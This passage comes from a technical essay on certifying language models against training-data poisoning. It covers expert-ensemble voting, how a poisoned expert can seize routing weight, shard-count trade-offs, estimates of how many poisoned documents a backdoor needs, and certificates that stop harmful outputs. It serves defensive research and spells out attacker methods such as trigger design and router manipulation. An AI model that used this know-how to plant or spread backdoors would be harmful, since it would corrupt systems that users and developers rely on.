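G > 2 × (the sum of the k largest weights).

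The ordinary vote is the special case in which S experts have equal weight and each assigns probability 1 to a single token. The gap is then (n₁ − n₂)/S, and the condition becomes n₁ − n₂ > 2k.

Since the gap cannot exceed 1, the k largest weights must add up to less than one half. If any expert has at least half the weight, the radius is zero, even when all the experts agree. The table shows three cases, each with three experts.

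| Weights | Each clean expert's probabilities for A and B | Gap | Gap after corrupting the heaviest expert | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 0 | 1 | −0.70 | 0 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.13 | 0 |

In the first case, the three experts agree completely, but the first has more weight than the other two combined. Poisoning both light experts would not change the result, since A would still lead by 0.70. But an attacker can easily identify the heavy expert. If the targeted prompts are about medicine, it is the one trained on medical text.

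Equal weights fix this in the second case but not in the third, where the clean experts give A a lower probability. The two clean experts give A only 0.6 each, while the poisoned one gives B a probability of 1, so B wins. If each expert instead cast one vote for its most probable token, A would lead 3 to 0 before the poisoning and still win 2 to 1 after it. A discrete vote limits how much a poisoned expert can change the result by giving one token a very high probability.

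By this measure, the film-review prompts in Li and colleagues' ensemble have a radius of zero, because one expert has 0.66 of the weight. For the bills from Congress, the three largest weights add up to 0.45, so the radius could be at least 3 if all the experts were certain of the same token and the weights were fixed, but the weights in branch-train-merge are not fixed.

### How a poisoned expert can gain weight

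Branch-train-merge gives more weight to experts that predicted the text so far well. Suppose a medical prompt gives the medical expert a weight of 0.85, the law expert 0.10 and the code expert 0.05, and the attacker has poisoned the code expert. The next token in the prompt is part of a trigger. The clean experts gave it a probability of 0.1%, but the poisoned one has seen the trigger many times and gave it 50%. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the matching probability and rescales the results to add up to 1:

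- medicine: 0.85 × 0.001 = 0.00085, which becomes 0.03
- law: 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001, which becomes 0.004
- code: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which becomes 0.96

In this invented example, one token raises the poisoned expert's weight from 5% to 96%. A model can't easily predict the first token of a trigger that appears at random places. But many triggers are several tokens long, and a model that has memorized one can predict the rest from its beginning.

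A certificate has to assume an even worse case, in which the poisoned expert gives the whole prompt a probability of 1. Clean experts give any particular 100-token prompt a probability so close to zero that the poisoned expert would get nearly all the weight. The provable radius is then zero for almost every prompt, however evenly the clean experts shared the weight.

In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains the row of numbers that the router uses to score that owner's expert, so poison in the owner's data can affect the row. A malicious or hacked owner could also replace the row directly. Suppose three experts score 3, 2 and 1 on a token. Softmax, the usual way of turning scores into weights, gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third owner multiplies the whole row by 10, its expert's score becomes 10 and its weight rises above 0.99.

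The constant that FlexOlmo subtracts from each private expert's score would not prevent this, because a large enough row would overcome it. The developer could rescale all the rows to the same length, but the attacker could still aim the row at the tokens that matter for the attack.

The weighted certificate would not apply to FlexOlmo even with a fixed router. The proof depends on each expert contributing probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. FlexOlmo's experts contribute vectors of any size, so an expert with a small weight can still have a large effect. *FlexMoRE* keeps the same kind of router and would have the same problems.

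*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about routers in general, citing recent attacks on routing as a reason not to treat a learned router as a security boundary. Its design restricts who can use certain experts by hiding them before the router chooses.

c-BTM is the safest of the three designs in this respect. If its cluster centres come from trusted text and stay frozen, a poisoned expert cannot raise its own weight, and the weighted certificate holds. An attacker can still choose a trigger with words typical of the poisoned cluster, such as "recipe" and "wine" for the cluster on food. This would move the prompt closer to that cluster and give its expert more weight. The certificate would remain valid, because it uses the weights for the prompt with the trigger in it, but the radius for that prompt would probably be zero.

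### Another meaning of "robust"

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, prove guarantees for systems that combine separately trained experts. "Robust" in the title means that the system performs well whatever mixture of the original datasets its users' text resembles, and does not refer to poisoning.

The theory treats this as a game. The experts are already trained and stay frozen. A gate, which acts as a router, chooses the experts' weights for each text. An opponent then chooses the mixture of datasets on which the system does worst, for example 90% code and 10% encyclopedia articles. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the system's probabilities match those of the data exactly and grows as they move apart. Cortes and colleagues prove that one gate can keep the error low for every mixture.

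Cortes and colleagues call specialized experts the ideal case and redundant ones the worst, whereas for a vote it is the other way round. If the experts' datasets don't overlap and are balanced, the system's worst error is no greater than that of its weakest expert. If the experts are identical, the system does only as well as one of them. Overlap also affects how many examples the gate needs in order to learn. One term in the relevant bound is about 1 for experts that don't overlap, but for identical experts it rises to the square root of the number of experts, which is 3 for nine experts.

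In one of their experiments, they trained one expert on number sequences that count up and another on sequences that count down. After 41, the first predicts 42 and the second predicts 40. A gate that uses the rest of the sequence can choose correctly, but a vote would be tied 1 to 1. When the test sequences were split about evenly between the two kinds, the gated pair did better than single models with more parameters, including one trained on the exact mixture used in the test.

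Cortes and colleagues also tried three language models with 1.6 billion parameters each, trained on Wikipedia, code and educational web pages. With a gate of only 2.5 million parameters, the three models had an average loss per token of 4.734, compared with 4.829 for a single model of the same total size, so their perplexity was about 9% lower.

The theory also helps explain how equal weights can increase loss. Suppose eight perfect experts cover eight datasets with no overlap, and each expert's weight is the same for every text. Only one expert gives a particular text any probability, so the system's probability is that expert's probability multiplied by its weight. At least one expert must have a weight of 1/8 or less, so on that expert's dataset the system's loss is at least log 8, or about 2.08, higher than the expert's own.

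That loss is for a whole text. Over 1,000 tokens it averages about 0.002 per token, which is hardly noticeable, because Bayes' rule needs only the first few words to shift nearly all the weight to the right expert. A system that had to keep the weights equal at every token, as a vote does, could incur the full loss at each one, which in the worst case would make its perplexity eight times as high. Real experts have much more in common than this worst case assumes, and flattening the weights in c-BTM raised perplexity by about 16%, from 13.01 to 15.04.

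None of these results limits the damage from poisoning. The theorem assumes that each expert matches its dataset closely, and an expert trained on a poisoned dataset may match it perfectly, including the poisoned text. A robust gate would then reproduce that text as faithfully as the rest. The gate also learns from all the datasets together, so a document in one of them could change the weight the gate gives to every expert.

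### Voting within each domain

A developer could try to get both specialization and redundancy by splitting the corpus twice. A frozen rule would first sort documents into domains, and a hash function would then divide each domain into shards. Each shard would train one expert, so every domain would have a group of experts with roughly the same knowledge. The same rule would assign each prompt to a domain, and that domain's experts would vote on the answer.

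With 8 domains and 63 shards in each, there would be 504 experts. The radius within a domain could be at most (63 − 1)/2 = 31. The figures for this design come from the formulas for a vote and a weighted mixture, not from a trained model.

If all 504 experts voted together and agreed, the radius would be 251. Voting within domains reduces this largest possible radius by about seven eighths, but only experts trained on the relevant domain have to agree, and only 63 models have to run for each prompt. To cover the 250 documents of the gibberish attack, each domain would need 501 shards, or 4,008 experts in all.

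The developer could also let several domains take part, each with its own weight. A domain with weight W would divide it equally among its 63 experts, so corrupting one expert would move the gap by at most 2W/63. The table compares the options for a prompt that mainly concerns medicine. In the middle row, the medical domain has a weight of 0.85 and two other domains have weights of 0.10 and 0.05.

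| Who votes | Radius if all the experts agree | Radius if only the medical experts are right |
|---|---|---|
| All 504 experts equally | 251 | None, because the wrong answer wins |
| Three groups, weighted 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 | 37 | 25 |
| The 63 medical experts | 31 | 31 |

The last column assumes that the other experts all choose the same wrong answer, in which case leaving them out gives the best result. In the other column they answer correctly, and including them strengthens the certificate. The weights of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 gave a radius of zero with one expert per domain. They now give a radius of 25 or 37 because no single expert has much weight.

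The design has some practical advantages over a plain vote. If an attacker puts 31 poisoned documents in each of the eight domains, 248 in total, every unanimous answer still holds. An attacker who knows the sorting rule would instead put 32 in one domain, so the certificate can't cover more than 31 poisoned documents in total. But an attacker who can write only on certain kinds of websites may be unable to do that.

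The rule for choosing domains has to meet the same conditions as any other shared component, so it can't learn from the experts or the corpus it sorts. It also has to choose domains that suit the prompt. For legal contracts, Li and colleagues' ensemble gave a weight of 0.30 to the expert on general web pages, 0.21 to the one on case law and 0.14 to the one on Supreme Court opinions, so no single domain was clearly the right one. If the rule sends a prompt to a group that wasn't trained on the subject, its 63 experts may split their votes, which leaves the answer with a small radius, or they may agree on a wrong answer, which then gets a large radius.

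Within a domain, the experts are again trained on random splits, which did worst in both branch-train-merge studies. Each expert would train on only 1/63 of its domain's text after the seed phase. Specialization narrows the task, but each expert still needs enough text to learn it.

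## How many shards a pretraining corpus can support

The number of shards a corpus can support depends on how much poisoned data the developer wants to certify against, and on how weak the experts can get before their outputs no longer agree on the right answer.

### The radius and the size of each expert

A radius of 250 takes 501 experts in complete agreement. Suppose instead that only a share p of the S experts choose the winner and all the rest choose the same runner-up. The lead is then (2p − 1) × S, and a radius of k requires

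S ≥ (2k + 1)/(2p − 1).

A radius of 250 takes 627 experts at 90% agreement and 2,505 at 60%. Adding experts leaves each with less text, which can weaken them and make them disagree more, so the developer then needs even more experts.

A corpus of 10 trillion tokens split 501 ways gives each expert about 20 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 1 billion parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the best ratio stays constant as the computing budget grows, so the same rule can apply to large and small experts.

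A scaling law gives a rough idea of how much each expert would lose. This is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. The best-known one comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original formula fitted them poorly. Most of the mismatch came from rounding in the published numbers, and the rest arose because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

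L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two are the penalties for a limited model and limited text.

The table applies this formula to an even split of the 10 trillion tokens, with 20 tokens per parameter throughout.

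| Shards | Largest radius | Tokens per shard | Parameters per expert | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 trillion | 500 billion | 1.89 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 4 | 1.1 trillion | 56 billion | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| 51 | 25 | 196 billion | 9.8 billion | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| 101 | 50 | 99 billion | 5 billion | 2.22 | 9.2 |
| 501 | 250 | 20 billion | 1 billion | 2.53 | 12.6 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 2 billion | 100 million | 3.44 | 31.1 |

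Each expert's perplexity is nearly twice that of the single large model with 501 shards, but only about 10% higher with nine. The corresponding radius of 4 is useless against someone who can post 250 documents, but it could be useful if the attacker's budget is measured in websites or data owners.

These losses are for one expert trained without a shared seed model, and a vote among experts can be more accurate than any one of them. In the earlier results with random splits, however, eight such experts together still predicted text worse than one model trained on everything. The figures for the largest models are extrapolations, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. That range includes the 1-billion-parameter expert but not a 500-billion-parameter model. The original formula gives losses of 2.53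 for the small expert and 1.82 for the large model, which would widen the gap from 0.64 to 0.71.

### The same computation, spent differently

Splitting the corpus doesn't require more computation for training. By a common estimate, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so training 501 experts with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens each takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Training one 1-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus would take the same amount, because in both cases each token passes through a model of that size once.

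A developer with that budget and no interest in certificates would spend it differently, though.

| Training plan | Operations | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 501 models, 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens each | 6 × 10²² | 2.53 for each model |
| One model, 1 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 2.21 |
| One model, 22 billion parameters, 450 billion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 2.05 |
| One model, 500 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.89 |

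The model with 22 billion parameters uses less than a twentieth of the corpus and still does much better than any of the 501 experts. The voting method therefore uses computation inefficiently as well as data, because each expert has to learn the same basic skills separately.

Making the experts larger would help only up to a point. With 20 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss above 2.17 however many parameters the expert has. Training on the same text more than once might lower the loss further, but the formula doesn't account for repetition. Gururangan and colleagues trained on a corpus of academic papers for about two passes and saw no overfitting.

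The saving in computation also applies only to training. Each query has to pass through all 501 experts, which takes about as much computation per token as running one model with 500 billion parameters.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that no defence can do much better than a vote. If they are right, a cleverer defence probably couldn't reach the same radius while training its models on much more data.

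Suppose even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean training examples to answer a particular question correctly with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that if a defender has N examples, some of which may be poisoned, an attacker can reduce the answer to guesswork under any defence by inserting and removing N/n examples, up to a constant factor. For example, if a skill takes 20 million documents to learn and the corpus contains 10 billion, N/n is 500.

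Intuitively, a learner needs at least n examples to learn the task. If one in every n examples is bad, a random sample of n will contain about one bad example, so the learner can't count on a clean sample of that size.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for two kinds of task at opposite extremes, but not in general. They call the easiest "bijection uncovering". Suppose someone has already sorted photographs of animals perfectly into k piles, one per species, and the learner only has to match each pile to its name. A random labelled photograph gives the name of one pile, so the learner needs on the order of k photographs to find a particular pile's name. An attacker can swap the labels "cat" and "dog" on every photograph of either animal, about 2N/k photographs in all. A learner that gets the names only from the labels will then call cats dogs. The lethal dose is therefore proportional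 to N divided by the number of examples needed, as the conjecture requires.

"Instance memorization" is the other extreme, where there are m questions and the answer to one reveals nothing about the others, as in a phone book. The learner has to see on the order of m random entries before it is likely to have seen a particular person's number. The attacker needs to change only the copies of that entry, of which there are N/m on average, so the lethal dose is again on the order of N/n. Wang and colleagues also proved the same relationship for classes of points that form overlapping Gaussian clouds.

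If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A developer can divide N examples into N/n shards, each just large enough for the most data-efficient learner. If the winner leads by 60% of the votes, the radius is about 0.3 × N/n, and no other defence could exceed some constant multiple of N/n. A defence that tolerated five times as much poison would not contradict the conjecture, and it would be a great practical advance.

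Finding learners that need less data may be the more promising way to a larger radius. Wang and colleagues tried this with data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images. On CIFAR-10, the small photographs from earlier, their augmented models needed about half as much data for the same accuracy. This allowed twice as many shards, and the certified number of changes roughly doubled. On German traffic signs, the models needed a quarter to a third as much data, and the certified number more than tripled.

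Wang and colleagues also examined a defence that labels an image by looking at the most similar training images. It tolerated much more poison than an ordinary vote when modest accuracy was enough. When they used the same similarity measure inside each voting model, the vote became about as robust. The defence's advantage had come from a learner that needed less data.

Some related limits have full proofs. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) considers an attacker who knows the test question and may change a fraction η of the training data. For any learner, there are tasks on which the expected error is at least η(d − 1)/16, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a class of models can assign labels in every possible combination. With d = 1,001 and η = 0.1%, the error is at least 6.25%. The proof relies on inputs so rare that the attacker can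 change every copy. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) covers tasks that no model in the class fits perfectly. The smallest extra error a learner can guarantee on these tasks is on the order of √(dη), which is worse than the first bound when η is small.

The conjecture is hard to apply to a real corpus. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that n is usually unknown, and that the conjecture can be too pessimistic about attackers who only insert data and want to raise the overall error rate. In its tests on simple linear models, 3% poison raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits and by more than 30 points on a spam-filtering dataset. Someone who plants text on the web can mostly only insert data, but a backdoor targets particular prompts,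 which is closer to the attack in the conjecture.

### Common skills and rare facts

The value of n varies by question. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a 1 is easier to learn than an 8. The differences are far greater in a language model. A shard of 20 billion tokens contains many examples of ordinary grammar and many mentions of the capital of France, so 501 experts could plausibly agree on both, but the shard may not contain the birthplace of a minor composer.

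It is easy to calculate how many shards would contain a rare fact. Suppose that c documents state the fact and a hash function assigns each to one of S shards, effectively at random. A particular shard misses all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^c, so the expected number of shards with at least one is

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^c].

Half the shards contain the fact when c is about S × ln 2, or 0.69 × S. The table gives the result for 501 shards.

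| Documents that state the fact | Shards with at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 91 |
| 347 | about 250 |
| 1,000 | 433 |

On average, a fact must appear in about 3,400 documents before every shard contains at least one of them and all 501 experts could have learned it. These figures come from probability theory, not from a trained model, and they optimistically assume that an expert learns a fact from one document.

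Experiments suggest that one exposure to a fact is far too few for a model to learn it reliably. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models with 360 million parameters whose training text contained invented facts. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those facts rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar pattern with real facts in checkpoints of the open model OLMo, which was more likely to recall a fact the more often it appeared in the training data.

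If each expert needs 300 exposures, a fact has to appear about 150,000 times in the corpus before all 501 can learn it, compared with 300 times for a single model. Larger models may learn from fewer exposures, so the number per model is uncertain, but splitting the corpus still multiplies it by 501.

A vote can still succeed when only some experts know the answer. Suppose 250 experts give the composer's correct birthplace and the other 251 guess, with no wrong answer getting more than 10 votes. The correct answer leads by 240, and its radius is 119. But if the 251 all guess Vienna because many composers were born there, Vienna wins by one vote. Models trained on similar text may well share such a misconception.

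No defence could protect a very rare fact against much poison. If ten documents give one birthplace for a person and an attacker adds ten equally credible documents that give another, nothing in the corpus shows which set is genuine. About ten poisoned documents are therefore enough to corrupt the fact, however the developer trains the model. Without an attack, a single model would at least give the correct birthplace, whereas a vote among 501 experts probably would not.

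The same corpus can therefore support hundreds of shards for some questions and only a few for others. The certificate is most useful for behaviour that models can learn from almost any text, such as the fluent writing that the gibberish backdoor disrupts.

### The best number of clusters in c-BTM

Gururangan and colleagues measured how far they could divide a corpus before the experts trained on its parts got worse. They kept the total amount of training text fixed and varied the number of clusters from 1 to 128. With 168 billion tokens, 16 clusters gave the lowest perplexity on both web pages and academic papers. With 21 billion tokens, eight clusters were best for experts of both 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Beyond the best number, each expert had too little data, although at the largest budget even 128 clusters did better than one model.

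The best number of clusters rises with the size of the corpus, but these two results don't show how fast. It doubled when the data grew eightfold. At that rate, the best number for 10 trillion tokens would be about 60. If the best cluster size instead stayed at the larger budget's 10.5 billion tokens, the number would be about 950. The experiments tested only powers of two, so either guess could be far off.

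These numbers apply only to clusters of similar documents. Random clusters, like those in a certified vote, did worse than a single model.

### What an attack might need in practice

The certificate assumes that one poisoned document can completely change an expert's vote. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to make a model produce gibberish, and 250 were enough. An attacker who wanted to control a majority of 501 experts in the same way would need 250 documents in each of 251 shards:

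251 × 250 = 62,750.

An attacker could poison an undefended model with 250 documents. On this estimate, splitting the corpus means the attack needs about 250 times as many, although the developer can prove only that it needs more than 250. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured for planted comments, the attacker would have to post about 1.6 million comments. The poisoned documents would still make up only about 0.001% of the corpus.

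An attacker needs to know the hash function to aim documents at particular shards. If the developer keeps it secret, the documents land at random, and the attacker needs about 125,000 of them to get 250 into each of half the shards. The certificate doesn't depend on this secrecy, so a leak would halve the number of documents the attacker needs in practice but leave the radius unchanged.

The figure of 63,000 is an extrapolation, since nobody has tried this attack on 501 separately pretrained models. The main uncertainty is the threshold, which lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents per model, so the total could be closer to 25,000. The size of the experts matters less, since Souly and colleagues found that the attack worked on models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters trained on similar amounts of text. A more efficient attack might need even fewer documents.

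Other attacks need many more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 into the training data of two models close in size to these experts. After post-training, their agent backdoor, triggered by a rare string of characters, succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the model with 600 million parameters and on 20.8% for the one with 1.7 billion. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, which would not be enough to win a vote. Putting 50,000 documents in each of 251 shards would take more than 12 million. The small experts in a vote might also be safer against this attack because larger models were easier to backdoor.

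Results near a threshold vary a lot between training runs. With half a million poisoned documents and a file path as the trigger, Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 24% to 84% of prompts for the middle-sized model, depending on the random seed. Pallakonda and colleagues saw similar variation in 161 fine-tuning runs, where the seed often determined whether the model learned the backdoor at all. An attacker would therefore have to put extra poison into each shard to be confident of winning a majority.

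The estimate depends most on the assumption that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training text. Suppose instead that an attack works only if poison makes up 0.1% of a model's training text. Against one model trained on the whole corpus, the attacker would need 10 billion tokens of poison. Against 501 experts, the attacker would need to poison only 0.1% of the text in 251 shards, or about 5 billion tokens. Splitting the corpus would then roughly halve the amount of poison needed. In the single-neuron theory of Seddik and Seddik, a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed share of poison, so under that theory splitting would have no practical benefit.

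The theory of pretraining poisoning by Halder and colleagues suggests when one bad document is likely to matter. It uses a simplified linear model that learns many separate features from training examples that each provide information about only one feature. If a feature has three clean examples, a single poisoned example is a quarter of the evidence and can change the model's estimate substantially, but if it has 3,000, the same example has little effect.

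If an attacker poisons a share ε of the data, and the model limits the influence of extreme examples in the best way for that share, the damage grows as ε^(q/(q + 2)) when data are scarce and as ε^(2 − 2/q) when they are plentiful. Here q describes how common extreme examples are in the clean data, and a lower q means there are more of them. For q = 2 the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth when data are scarce and to a hundredth when they are plentiful.

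Halder and colleagues measured general damage to a model's predictions, not backdoors, so their exponents can't replace the figure of 250. But the mechanism is relevant to rare facts, because splitting the corpus leaves each shard with fewer clean documents about a subject, perhaps one or none. A single poisoned document could then determine that expert's answers about the subject. For such facts, the certificate's worst case may be realistic, and the attacker might need only a few hundred documents in total. The larger estimate is more plausible for common skills, where each expert has plenty of clean text. Backdoor triggers are harder to classify because clean text hardly ever contains them.

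A developer could guarantee some of the practical protection by proving that each expert needs more than one poisoned document to change its vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* does this for attackers who can change only the labels of training images. The method calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to produce each possible vote from each model, then finds the fewest changes that would alter the winner. For the median CIFAR-10 image, ten models analysed this way could withstand 26.5% more label changes than 1,000 models analysed under the usual worst-case assumption.

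A similar proof for pretraining would greatly reduce the number of shards needed. If every expert needed at least ten poisoned documents to change its vote, 51 experts in complete agreement would have a radius of 26 × 10 − 1 = 259. Each could train on 196 billion tokens, with an estimated loss of 2.13 instead of 2.53. But the exact calculation works only for idealized, infinitely wide networks, and it covers only changed labels, while an attacker on the web can write whole documents.

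## Certifying generated text

The proof for a vote assumes that the models choose from a fixed list of answers, as image classifiers do. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens. Many of them are equally good, so two competent models will seldom write the same one. Each token also depends on those before it, so if poisoned models change the third word of an answer, the clean models have to continue from the changed text.

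Ghitu and Wicker, who built the tool-use ensemble described earlier, showed in February 2026 how a vote can still give a guarantee for generated text.

### Stability and validity

Certificates for generated text can offer two guarantees. Stability means that no poisoning within the budget can change the output at all, while validity means that no such poisoning can produce a particular harmful output. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the clean system's answer begins with "Sorry". An attack that changes this to "No" breaks stability but does no harm. Changing it to "Sure" also breaks validity, and the rest of the answer may well follow from that word.

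Validity is usually easier to prove because the harmful option starts with few votes. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds the fewest models an attacker must corrupt to make a chosen target win. The attacker does best by taking votes from the leading option until it ties with the next, then from both, and so on, giving each vote taken to the target. The table shows this for 20 models voting on a first word, with "Sure" as the target.

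| Corrupted models | "Sorry" | "No" | "I" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

"Sure" wins after five corruptions, so the radius for validity is 4. The radius for stability is 0, because one corrupted model is enough to put "No" ahead of "Sorry". Comparing only "Sorry" and "Sure" would give a gap of 7 and a validity radius of 3. The algorithm certifies a radius of 4 because the attacker also has to overtake "No".

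The same calculation works for any vote. Let v_t be the target's votes and v_c the votes for each rival c. After k corruptions the target has v_t + k votes, so every rival has to be at v_t + k − 1 or below. The attack fails if the attacker would have to remove more than k votes to get them there:

Σ max(0, v_c − (v_t + k − 1)) > k.

For k = 4 the left side is 4 + 3 + 0 = 7, so the attack fails. For k = 5 it is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, and the attack succeeds.

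Validity is limited because someone has to name the harmful output. A certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "combine bleach and ammonia", and nobody can list every dangerous sentence. Validity suits tool calls much better because an agent has a known set of tools and the developer can check all of them.

### From one token to a whole answer

The models generate text by voting on each token in turn. For each vote, every model reads the prompt and the text so far, and the system adds the winning token to the text. If each of the first L votes has a radius of at least k, then k poisoned documents cannot change any of the first L tokens, which is proved one token at a time.

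1. The prompt is the same with or without the poison. At most k models change their votes, so the first token stays the same.
2. Suppose the first i − 1 tokens are the same. Every clean model then reads exactly what it would have read without the poison, and it casts the same vote. At most k votes change, so token i is also the same.

The certified radius of the text is the smallest radius among its tokens. If four tokens have radii of 9, 7, 3 and 8, the first two have a radius of 7 and all four have a radius of 3. A corrupted model stays corrupted throughout the answer, so the attacker doesn't need new poisoned documents for each token. For the same reason, a longer answer doesn't let k poisoned documents corrupt more than k models.

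For validity, the developer gives the models the beginning of the harmful phrase and calculates whether an attacker could force the phrase's next token. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius, so an attacker with that many poisoned documents cannot force any token of the phrase in its place. This guarantee is stronger than a developer needs to stop the exact phrase, because the attacker has to force every token with the same poisoned documents. If even one token has a radius of 9, nine poisoned documents cannot produce the phrase.

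The proof also requires each clean model to repeat its vote exactly, which random sampling can prevent. Chatbots usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how strongly they favour the most likely one. Ghitu and Wicker used temperatures from 0.15 to 0.8. A developer can sample and still keep the votes fixed by computing each random number from the prompt and the token's position. If the random numbers are fresh each time, a radius calculated in one run gives no guarantee for the next.

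Using the same random number for all the models also helps. Suppose 20 models each give "Sorry" a probability of 70% and "No" 30%. With separate random numbers, the vote will be about 14 to 6, which has a radius of 3, but if the models share a number, they all choose the same word and the radius is 9.

### Votes on phrases and on meaning

Voting on every token is slow because all the models have to wait for each result. Ghitu and Wicker also let each model write several tokens alone and then vote on the whole phrase. The proof stays the same, with phrases in place of labels, but the votes scatter. Suppose nine models advise a patient about a medicine:

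- four write "Take it with food"
- three write "Take it with meals"
- two write "Take this with food"

The leading phrase wins by one vote, so its radius is 0, although all the models give the same advice. In a token-by-token vote, "Take" would win 9 to 0, "it" 7 to 2 and "with" 9 to 0. If the two models that voted for "this" still vote for "food", it wins 6 to 3 and the sentence has a radius of 1.

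In tests with five-token phrases, the validity guarantees were similar to those from token votes and took about a fifth as many model calls. Stability was also similar over the first ten tokens. Ghitu and Wicker found that later phrases were more robust because well-aligned models often gave the same stock refusal, and they add that the effect is stronger when each shard has little data. A long certified text may therefore be a stock refusal.

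Counting answers that mean the same thing as the same vote also reduces scattering. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) applies this to software that infers a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Each shard of examples yields a program, and programs that behave alike on a set of test inputs vote together, even if their code differs. The certificate covers the winning behaviour. The vocabulary of possible programs must be fixed in advance, because if it were drawn from the examples, one corrupted example could affect several shards.

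Ordinary prose has no such test of behaviour, so a developer would need a judge to label the responses. *SMSR* (2026), a defence for AI agents whose stored memories may contain poison, runs a model several times, each time on a random selection of memories. A judge labels each response correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns a response with the label that wins the vote. The paper reports that attackers can exploit a vote based on exact string matches.

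For a certificate against poisoned pretraining, all the votes would also share the judge, and a judge trained on web text might have the same backdoor. Even with a clean judge, the vote would certify only the label, so the system might still return a poisoned model's response that passes as correct but contains a subtle flaw.

### Experiments with fine-tuned models

Ghitu and Wicker's largest test was of the tool-use ensemble. They restricted its data to 150 tools and counted every tool other than the ensemble's choice as harmful. The median radius of 249 means that, in at least half of the test cases, nearly all 500 copies chose the same tool.

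Freezing the first 13 layers of the model and training only the last three made the ensemble about six times faster than the original, which took 150 seconds per response on one processor. But accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, and the median radius fell to 163.

The other tests used the 20 shards of human preference data, for which people had compared pairs of chatbot responses. The largest possible radius was 9. Ghitu and Wicker tuned three base models. For validity, the harmful target was the response in each pair that was more helpful but potentially unsafe. They assumed that the model had already written the beginning of this response, which favours the attacker.

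The table gives the share of prompts with a certified first token, then the horizon, which is the average number of tokens the certificate covers. The stability results use plain votes, and the validity results use Targeted Partition Aggregation.

| Model and guarantee | First token, k = 1 | First token, k = 9 | Horizon, k = 1 | Horizon, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, stability | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
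| OLMo-1B, validity | 100% | 54.8% | 20.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B, stability | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-2B, validity | 100% | 26.2% | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, stability | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, validity | 100% | 38.6% | 25.4 | 8.6 |

The plain vote can guarantee about six unchanged tokens against a single poisoned example, which is less than most sentences. Against nine poisoned examples, it guarantees less than one token on average. Run-off elections improved these figures but raised none of them above nine tokens.

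The way the team counted votes may explain part of this. According to an appendix, each model generated its answer only once for the stability tests, and the team reused the stored text. If two models' answers differ in their early words, the stored texts soon stop lining up, so the later votes scatter more than they would if both models continued the same text.

Ghitu and Wicker got much better results for groups of answers. An attacker who wants a user told to mix two dangerous chemicals may also have to win the vote on the next answer, when the user asks "Are you sure?" Suppose one poisoned document can overturn the first answer only through one of models 1 to 4, and the second only through one of models 6 to 9. One document can then overturn either answer but not both. Their method uses a mixed-integer linear program to find the choice of shards that lets the attacker overturn the most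 answers, and the attacker cannot overturn more than that number.

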